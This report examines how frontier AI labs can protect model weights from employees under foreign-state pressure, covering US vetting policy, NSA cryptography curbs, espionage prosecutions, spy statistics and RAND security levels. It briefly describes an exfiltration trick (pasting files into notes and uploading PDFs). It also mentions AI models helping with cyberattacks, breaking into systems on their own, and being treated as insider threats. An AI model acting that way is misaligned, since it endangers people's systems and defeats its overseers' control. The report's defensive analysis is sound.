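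The memorandum doesn't specify how the help would work. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would protect intelligence sources, but an employee might lose her access for reasons that neither she nor her employer could examine. The memorandum gives her no remedy, because its closing provisions rule out any right enforceable against the government.

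The memorandum binds federal agencies but leaves companies free to decline help with vetting. Agencies have some leverage over companies that want government business, because the memorandum directs several agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The policies don't cover refusing help with vetting, though a lab already in trouble with the Pentagon might hesitate to refuse it.

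### The reserve of AI experts

The same memorandum orders the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service, to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The reserve would consist of "non-governmental AI talent" who would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents it as a way to strengthen the supply of talent.

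The text creates no obligation to serve, despite the word "reserve". It contains no power to call anyone up, no penalty for refusing and no minimum term. It also leaves open whether members must be citizens or hold clearances, what happens if an employer objects, and whether a member may advise the government about a competitor. As written, the reserve looks more like a register of consultants than like Israel's reserve duty.

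Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form the vetting partnerships and start work on the reserve. Neither clause requires them to publish anything, and there is little public evidence of what they have done since, so it is hard to judge whether the vetting offer has protected any weights.

### Detachment 201

The Army had already secured the services of four technology executives in a more traditional way, by swearing them in as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve on 13 June 2025. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201, the Executive Innovation Corps. The four were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army described them as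 part-time senior advisers who would help it adopt new technology.

Nobody conscripted them, but an officer's commission is a real obligation, with an oath, a chain of command and military law that applies while the officer is on duty. In a national emergency declared by the president, federal law also allows the armed forces to order members of the Ready Reserve, which includes most part-time soldiers, to active duty for up to two years. The Army seems unlikely to send Meta's chief technology officer to a distant base against his will, but he has given the military a claim on his service that his colleagues have not.

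Most critics worried about financial conflicts of interest, since an executive who advises the Army on what technology it needs works for a company that may want to sell it that technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Army would keep the four away from projects that could benefit them or their companies financially, and would stop them from sharing information with their employers. Federal law also makes it a crime for an official to take part in government business that affects their employer's finances. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing weakened the Army's case, though there is no evidence that Weil had any part in the contract.

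Those safeguards are meant to keep the Army's secrets from reaching the companies, but a lab also has to worry about its own secrets reaching the Army. A senior executive knows what the next model can do, how the lab guards it and where the lab disagrees with the government. A commander would have very doubtful legal authority to order an officer to hand over an employer's trade secrets. A general is more likely to ask a lieutenant colonel a casual question, which is harder for a company to police.

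A dispute between a lab and the Pentagon would make this much worse. None of the four Detachment 201 officers worked for Anthropic, but an Anthropic executive with a commission would have spent the spring of 2026 answering both to the Army and to a company that was challenging the Pentagon in court. Even if he had behaved impeccably, his colleagues would have wondered what he was telling the Army. Detachment 201 is a small volunteer programme that does nothing to protect weights, and it raises concern more about the labs' independence than about theft.

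### Clearances for cryptography

In late 2026 the NSA took an interest in one kind of AI research in particular. AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. On 6 December Reuters reported that the agency was weighing new rules for AI companies, citing two unnamed people. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the report, the proposals include:

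- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- a first look for the NSA at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking;
- limits on customers' ability to use commercial AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

The sources also told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. There is better evidence for the pauses than for the proposals. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that The Information and *The New York Times* had reported pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding days. The two companies jointly announced on 5 December that they had restricted what their models could do in this area. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely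 they would apply.

A clearance requirement would exclude most foreign staff, because the American government grants clearances only to citizens, apart from rare limited permissions for foreigners with skills it can't find elsewhere. Even a Canadian cryptographer with a green card, whom export law treats like an American, would normally be ineligible. Geo News notes that companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. One source added that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work because it had been classified, much as British physicists did in America in 1946.

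Clearances would also bring reporting duties that engineers without a clearance don't have, which might reveal some approaches by foreign services. But these duties would apply to cryptographers, who may have no access to the weights, and not to the infrastructure staff who do. The rules might even make weights a more attractive target, since a foreign state that stole an unrestricted model could use it for the research that American companies had stopped.

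OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Other companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would hurt national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans couldn't.

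Soghoian is probably right about a permanent ban, but a short pause is easier to defend. On 2 December the NSA and American technology firms announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. If a pause gives engineers time to replace a broken system before criminals learn how to attack it, it is useful even if Chinese labs catch up later. But the drawbacks grow quickly as the pause gets longer. One of Reuters' sources put the delay at Anthropic at nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones.

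### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA made a similar attempt in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing their own strong encryption methods. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its members might break arms export rules by publishing or discussing cryptography where foreigners could learn of it. He did not mention his employer, and the NSA later denied asking him to write.

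The letter had an effect although it was not an order. Ronald Rivest and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing out their paper on the RSA encryption method for several months while lawyers considered the risk. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers at a conference that October in place of two of his students, because the university's lawyers thought it could defend a professor more easily than a student.

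In 1978 the government went further and used a law that lets it keep inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and a group of inventors in Seattle had each applied for a patent on an encryption device. At the NSA's request, both received secrecy orders and faced up to two years in prison if they discussed their inventions. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months. That May the Justice Department advised the White House that using arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment.

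The NSA then settled for voluntary review. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, and academic cryptography still grew into a large international field.

The old dispute also shows that secrecy rules can fit foreign researchers badly. In January 1987, at the request of the US Army, the American patent office imposed a secrecy order that barred three Israelis, Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, from discussing their own work. They had done the research in Israel and had already presented it abroad. The government soon withdrew the order.

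Today's proposals resemble the first look that the NSA obtained in 1981, but the agency is in a stronger position now. Professors built their careers on publication and had universities to defend them, whereas AI companies lose little by keeping their findings secret, and several want government contracts. Rivest and Hellman were developing better ways to protect information, while the AI companies stopped work that could break protections already in use, so publishing a finding could do immediate harm. The Justice Department's free speech argument also applies less clearly to a rule about who may run an experiment inside a company than to one about who may publish.

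A 1970s objection to making researchers report findings only to the NSA is still a good one. The agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so if it learns of a weakness first, it can have the weakness fixed or quietly exploit it. The researcher could not be sure which it had chosen.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee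 all of it.

None of these layers concerns nationality, vetting, clearances or foreign contacts. The signatories were mainly worried about what models might do, such as helping with cyberattacks or breaking into systems by themselves, after several companies disclosed incidents of that kind. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, and could add rules on staff at those meetings.

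The accord may nevertheless increase the number of people with sensitive access. An outside auditor testing a lab's controls may need to learn how they work and perhaps where they fail. Khan got into Urenco's secrets through a poorly monitored subcontractor. Labs that hire auditors in a hurry will need to find out who those auditors employ.

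## Court cases and personnel statistics on insiders

Three American prosecutions give the best public evidence of how foreign states get material from technology companies' staff. They concern an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, a Google engineer who copied AI trade secrets, and Twitter employees who looked up Saudi dissidents. Only in the Twitter case does a conviction for working for a foreign state still stand, and that case did not involve AI.

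### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI security team swept an executive conference room in San Francisco and found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He is a Saudi national and a US permanent resident. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years and doesn't require proof that he stole anything or acted for anyone else.

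The evidence that he planted the device looks strong, though no jury has heard it. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that cameras showed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. At about the same time, he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a similar recorder in another room. Investigators also accuse him of using his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

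In *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, Forlini (2026) calls the employee's return to the room a continued breakdown in security. That may be unfair, because letting him come back gave investigators their clearest pictures of him. OpenAI also restricted his access at some point between the discovery and the arrest, and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

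Prosecutors have not said what he wanted to do with the recordings. They raised his Saudi contacts when asking the court to keep him in jail as a flight risk. The claims and replies below come mainly from the Associated Press's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

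| Prosecutors' account | Defence's reply |
|---|---|
| He was about to leave for Saudi Arabia with his wife and baby on one-way tickets for 12 October | He bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend about two months' paternity leave there, and often books one-way flights |
| A Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the day after his arrest | The official is the wife's brother-in-law and used no military money |
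| He has money, Saudi bank accounts and a foreign government's support, so he has little reason to stay for trial | He has lived in America for 15 years, had a citizenship interview in November and offered nearly all his assets as security |
| A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture | No specific reply reported |

The last claim matters most for the question of state pressure. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote, according to the prosecutors. Alfozan seemed to agree but said he would stay at OpenAI until his shares had vested. On their own, the messages describe a job offer, which an AI engineer at a famous company probably gets often, but they would also fit the early stages of an intelligence approach. Prosecutors have published nothing that settles which it was. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character"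 (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement doesn't cover other confidential documents or what people said in the conference room. Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. But the defence's motion for release quoted prosecutors as having found "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging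 OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover any bond he set, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November Tse changed his mind and set a bond of $1 million. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. The hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

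Prosecutors had shown plenty of contact with Saudi officials, including the consulate's letter, but they lacked evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government. The Jerusalem Post overstated the weakness of their case when it reported that they had shown no proof of ties to that government.

According to *The Wall Street Journal*, investigators were considering in October whether he had gathered information to offer to the Saudi government without being recruited, which would make him a volunteer. He faces no such charge, and nobody alleges that Saudi Arabia compelled him.

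The case also shows a gap in controls based on export law, since the deemed-export rule doesn't cover permanent residents such as Alfozan. A hidden microphone is much better suited to stealing know-how than to stealing model weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked at Google as a software engineer. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's network to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). According to the indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

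The material concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. It would help a company build the machines that train a model, but it didn't include any model's weights.

While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, writing that he wanted to help China have internationally competitive computing power. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

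A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires prosecutors to prove that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence of such knowledge or intent.

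The judge upheld Ding's theft convictions. Each carries up to ten years in prison, compared with 15 for economic espionage. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The jury and the judge disagreed about what the talent application and the investor presentations proved. The judge's view seems better on the facts reported. A founder who wants public money will naturally tell officials that his company serves national policy, and this doesn't show that he stole on their behalf. Still, if the programme had accepted him, the city would have supported a business founded on stolen technology, and could have benefited from the theft without asking him to take anything.

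On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. China Money Network still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after his acquittal on those counts. Counts of AI spies based on news reports could repeat this kind of error.

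No evidence in the case shows that China compelled or recruited him. The closest he came to dealing with the state was his own offer to help Shanghai.

### The Saudi agents at Twitter

The Twitter case is the clearest of the three, because a jury heard evidence of payment by a foreign official and the main conviction was upheld on appeal. Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 (Ballotpedia, *Abouammo v. United States*). He managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, which gave him access to a tool for looking up users' private details (Collins, 2026).

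A senior aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, cultivated Abouammo through that job. When they met in London in December 2014, the aide gave him a luxury watch worth at least $20,000. Within about a week, Abouammo was looking up the email address and phone number behind the account of a prominent anonymous critic of the royal family. The Center Square puts the payments to him at $300,000. The money went through a Lebanese bank account in a relative's name. When FBI agents questioned Abouammo at his home in Seattle, he produced a false invoice to pass the payments off as consulting fees.

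In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted the former Twitter employee of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and falsifying a record, but acquitted him of several other fraud charges. That December the trial judge sentenced him to three and a half years and denied his request for an acquittal or a new trial, in an order listed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). The appeal court upheld the convictions in 2024 but told the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

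On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned only a former Twitter employee's conviction for falsifying a document (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). His conviction for acting as a foreign agent stands. Prosecutors should have brought the falsification charge in Seattle, where he wrote the false invoice, and not in California, where the investigators were based. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that any effects of the invoice in California "were not elements of his crime" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*).

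The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, has never stood trial, so this account relies on the FBI's complaint of November 2019. He was a Saudi citizen who helped keep Twitter's site running, and his job gave him no reason to look at users' details. In Washington in May 2015, an intermediary introduced him to the same aide. He began looking up accounts about a week after he got back to San Francisco, and by November he had accessed the details of more than 6,000. The Saudi police had made emergency requests to Twitter about at least 33 of them. According to the complaint, he had drafted a note about asking the aide for a permanent job.

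Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, put him on leave and escorted him out of the building. The next day, before the FBI could charge him, he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. That may help explain why prosecutors in 2026 took Alfozan's plane tickets so seriously.

A jury found that the Saudi state had recruited Abouammo, and the FBI alleged that it had also recruited Alzabarah. It used gifts, money and, allegedly, the prospect of a job. A nationality check would have flagged Alzabarah but missed Abouammo, a dual US-Lebanese citizen.

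### No public case of legal coercion

No public case shows a state using a legal duty to coerce an employee of an AI company. The charges against Ding and Alfozan do not involve China's intelligence law or any country's conscription law, and neither case includes a reported threat to relatives.

A defendant who was threatened has good reason to say so, since a judge might shorten his sentence. None of these men is known to have reported a threat. But a defendant who fears for his parents may think it safer to say nothing, and an employee who refuses a demand may never appear in a court record.

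The GE Aviation case is probably the best record of how Chinese intelligence approaches an engineer. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for one of the company's engineers to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The hosts paid his travel costs and a fee. Xu then asked him for technical details of jet engine parts. The FBI had found out about the trip, and the engineer cooperated with the bureau. In 2018 the engineer helped lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

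Xu relied on flattery and small payments, and the engineer's trip home gave him the opportunity. A lab that looked only for threats or large bank transfers might have missed the approach.

### American spies since 1947

The longest run of statistics comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. Its researchers collect public information on Americans who spied, tried to spy or committed closely related offences. They record each person's birthplace, job, clearance, foreign ties, payment and motives. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 people from 1947 to 2001. More than four in five were born in the United States, and money was the most common motive.

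In *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2008) expanded the group to 173 people and compared them by when they began spying. Those who started in 1990 or later differed from the earlier spies. About a third were naturalised citizens, and more than half had relatives or other close ties abroad. Divided loyalty had replaced money as the leading motive, and 80 percent received no payment. Two-thirds had volunteered, as Fuchs, Hall and Khan had. A third edition, published in 2017, increased the total to 209 people and extended the period to 2015.

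Foreign ties did become more common among these spies, but the 2008 study had only a few dozen who began after 1990, so a handful of unusual cases could shift the percentages noticeably. The share of immigrants in the American population also rose over the same decades. The PERSEREC studies have no comparison group of clearance holders who didn't spy, so they can't show whether naturalised citizens were more likely to spy.

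They also cover only American citizens, which leaves out many of the people a lab would want to know about. Ding and Alzabarah would be excluded whatever they did, and so would Alfozan, even if a court convicted him now. An American lab that employs hundreds of foreigners can't estimate its own risk from these statistics.

Coercion was a motive in very few of the cases in the PERSEREC data, mostly from the early Cold War. Irvin Scarbeck, an American diplomat in Warsaw, is the clearest example. In 1960 the Polish secret police photographed him with his Polish lover and threatened to punish her. He gave them embassy documents, and an American court convicted him in 1961.

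The rarity of such cases is less reassuring for labs than it seems. Most American spies in the data were born in the United States, so a foreign government usually had none of their parents or siblings within reach. Scarbeck was vulnerable because he lived in Poland and loved somebody who couldn't leave. An engineer in San Francisco with parents in China or Iran is closer to Scarbeck's position than to the typical American spy's.

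### Risk by country of birth

Alex Nowrasteh, an immigration researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tried to supply the missing comparison in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He identified 1,485 spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. To get annual rates, he divided each total by the size of the corresponding population and by the 30 years.

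The annual chance that a native-born American spied and was caught was about 1 in 13.1 million. For someone born abroad, it was about 1 in 2.2 million, or six times as high. People born in China, Mexico, Iran, Taiwan and Russia made up 34.7 percent of all the spies.

His category is broad enough to include illegal exports, and the Mexican cases on that list probably have more to do with smuggled guns than with stolen secrets. The government was the victim in 83.3 percent of cases and private firms in 16.3 percent, so even the spying in the strict sense mostly happened in places unlike an AI lab.

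His rates also give absurd results when applied directly to a lab. A company with 2,000 foreign-born employees could expect one caught spy about every 1,100 years, yet prosecutors have charged engineers at two leading AI developers since 2024. The rates are so low because the population includes children, retired people and millions of workers with no access to anything a foreign state wants. A lab needs the rate among people with valuable access, which nobody has published.

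The sixfold ratio may apply to a lab better than the rates do, but it too could be very different there. Foreign-born people in America are more likely than natives to work in science and engineering, so a larger share of them have access to something worth stealing. Their jobs, rather than their birthplaces, may therefore explain part of the ratio. Comparing only engineers would probably narrow the gap, but I would not expect it to disappear, because foreign intelligence services seek out people with ties to their countries.

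### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to February 2022, with the stated aim of stopping economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case or published a full list, so the journalists Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) compiled their own from court records and official announcements for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases with 148 individual defendants. After they asked the department for comment, it removed 39 defendants from its website.

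About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many of the rest were in China, where American police couldn't arrest them, and others were still waiting for trial, so the lack of a conviction doesn't mean they were innocent. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. That figure is more informative than the conviction rate. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

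Some of the espionage cases were strong, including Xu's, which the department counted as a success. Another was that of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. She had won a place in a Chinese state talent programme, and her Chinese business partner had received government grants. These links to the state were much more concrete than Ding's single application.

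Many of the others were "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American agencies. These cases generally did not allege that the academic had passed secrets to China, and they often went badly:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced a trial that ended with a deadlocked jury in June 2021. A judge acquitted him that September.
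- Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw prosecutors drop all charges in January 2022.
- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese heritage, lost at trial. The jury convicted him of lying about his ties to China and of tax offences, but he served only two days in jail, followed by house arrest.

Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutors' decisions. He accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of lower standards for cases against people with ties to China. His review covered prosecutors' decisions in the cases they had, so it doesn't show whether investigators had scrutinized everyone equally.

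### How detection distorts the numbers

All these datasets count only people who were caught, and some people are more likely to be caught than others. The number of known spies in a group depends on how many of its members spy and what share of those spies the authorities detect. If investigators were three times as likely to detect a foreign-born spy as a native-born one, Nowrasteh's sixfold ratio would reflect a true ratio of two to one. If they were six times as likely, the two groups would spy at the same rate.

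Nobody knows the real detection ratio, but investigators clearly put a lot of effort into China. In July 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. That is nearly 900 a year, far more than the 77 public cases of the whole China Initiative. When investigators look harder at one group, they find more spies, but they also find undeclared bank accounts and false statements that they would have missed in people they scrutinized less.

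If prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence, fewer of that group's cases should hold up, so researchers can test for this indirectly by looking at what happens after charges. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, examined cases under the Economic Espionage Act from its passage in 1996 to 2015 and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names. About one in five defendants of Chinese or other Asian heritage were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with about one in ten defendants with Western names.

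Kim's result fits the suspicion that prosecutors charge Asian defendants on weaker evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, and cases that involve witnesses and companies in China may be harder to prove. The result is still good reason to treat arrests as a poor measure of guilt, and to count Alfozan only as charged and Ding as a thief but not a spy.

The true number of insiders could also be well above the number in court. Companies may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly, and a government may decide against a trial that would reveal how it found him, as the FBI did with Hall. Agents trained well by a professional service are probably harder to catch than an amateur who pastes Google's files into a notes application, so the missing insiders may be those who worked for the most capable states.

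## How model weights can be protected when an employee is under state pressure

A lab can set up its systems so that an employee who gives in to state pressure has little to hand over. It can't know in advance which employees a state will press, or stop officials in another country from visiting their parents. Most of the protective measures come from ordinary computer security and work the same way whatever the employee's motive. The two exceptions are the two-person rule, which can fail if one state has leverage over both people, and a safe way to report pressure, which is worth having because a coerced employee usually doesn't want to comply.

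### RAND's five levels

RAND introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale in its 2024 study of model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a system can probably stop. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each definition implies about staff, not RAND's wording.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What that implies about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The lab trusts its staff |
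| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | The lab mostly trusts its staff |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders | One employee may turn against the lab |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading hacking organisations, mostly states | A state may back an employee with its own hackers |
| SL5 | The same organisations' top-priority operations | A state may spend years on the lab and press several employees |

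Even SL5, the top security level, does not guarantee protection. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security.

A coerced employee fits this scale badly. She is an insider, which suggests SL3, but the state coercing her has the resources of an SL4 or SL5 attacker. A lab at SL3 might stop an angry engineer who acts alone but fail to stop the same engineer when an intelligence service is backing her.

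RAND drew up a benchmark of measures for each level, and a newer group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to work out how labs could meet the highest, SL5. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, described it in *Security* as about 40 people from across the industry. They want American labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028. It could involve disconnecting the systems that hold weights from outside networks and radically simplifying those systems, so that attackers have fewer places to try. It would also mean treating AI models as possible insider threats. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could still serve a model to customers at SL5.

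No lab publishes its security level, so the estimates come from outsiders. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some labs well behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices, and with part of another, a cap on outgoing data. Anthropic enforces the cap in its network, but SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay has much less information about OpenAI, so its estimate for the industry relies heavily on Anthropic, which discloses the most.

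Anthropic has also begun testing a more extreme measure, isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that these were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much they would slow its staff down, but had done little work on the corresponding physical security. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

### Fewer people with access

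The simplest protection is to let fewer people copy the weights. Most staff need to use a model, but hardly any need its files. RAND suggests copy-resistant interfaces, which let people run a model without being able to read out its weights. A researcher can then test the model but can't hand it over, even if a state threatens them. This also protects the researcher, as long as officials believe the researcher can't copy the weights.

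An incident at Anthropic shows the difference between using a model and copying it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms got a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's disclosures, they never reached the weights. If they had been working for a state, it would have had use of the model for those two weeks but no copy to run afterwards.

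Stray copies of model weights undo limits on who can access them. Thiergart said in 2025 that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected them to stop. Everyone who can open one of those machines becomes another person worth pressuring for the weights.

The people a state could press may also include employees of the lab's cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract the weights of Anthropic's Claude models without much difficulty, though at great risk to their own businesses. A state would care about which cloud employees are able to copy a customer's weights, even though almost none of them have permission to do so.

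Security plans deserve the same caution. Anthropic leaves parts of its security roadmap out of the public version, partly so that attackers learn less about its current protections, but it gives the full version to every full-time employee. This is useful because staff who know the goals can hold the company to them, but it also means that many people could disclose the unpublished parts to an official like the one in the London example.

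### The two-person rule and shared obligations

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, according to its February 2026 *Risk Report*. An employee under state pressure then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. She can also truthfully tell state officials that she can't get access alone.

Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights lowers the chance that at least one of them gives in to a state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 people can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance of giving in over some period. The chance that all 40 hold out is 0.99^40, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that at least one gives in. With five people, that chance falls to 4.9%.

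Now suppose that copying takes two people. The chance that none of the five gives in is 95.1%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4.8%. That leaves a chance of about 0.1% that at least two give in.

| Invented example | Chance that enough people give in |
|---|---|
| 40 people, any one can copy the weights | 33% |
| 40 people, two must act together | 6.1% |
| 5 people, any one can copy the weights | 4.9% |
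| 5 people, two must act together | 0.1% |
| The same 5, with a 1% chance that one state turns two of them together | about 1% |

An access list of 40 people with the two-person rule leaves slightly more risk than a list of five without it. A lab that adopts the rule but keeps a long list may therefore have reduced its risk less than it thinks.

The last row matters most for state pressure. Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if people give in independently of each other. Two employees with obligations to the same state may not, because one ministry can make the same threat to both in the same week. If there is a 1% chance that it threatens both and both give in, the risk rises to about 1%, roughly ten times the figure for independent people, however loyal the other three are. This worry is realistic, because the FBI says the same Saudi aide cultivated two Twitter employees, Ahmad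 Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, although each could look up users without the other's help.

A lab could require that the second person have no obligations to the first person's state. It would then have to know everyone's obligations, which passports don't reliably show. Hiring only Americans wouldn't solve the problem either, because all five would then have obligations to the US government.

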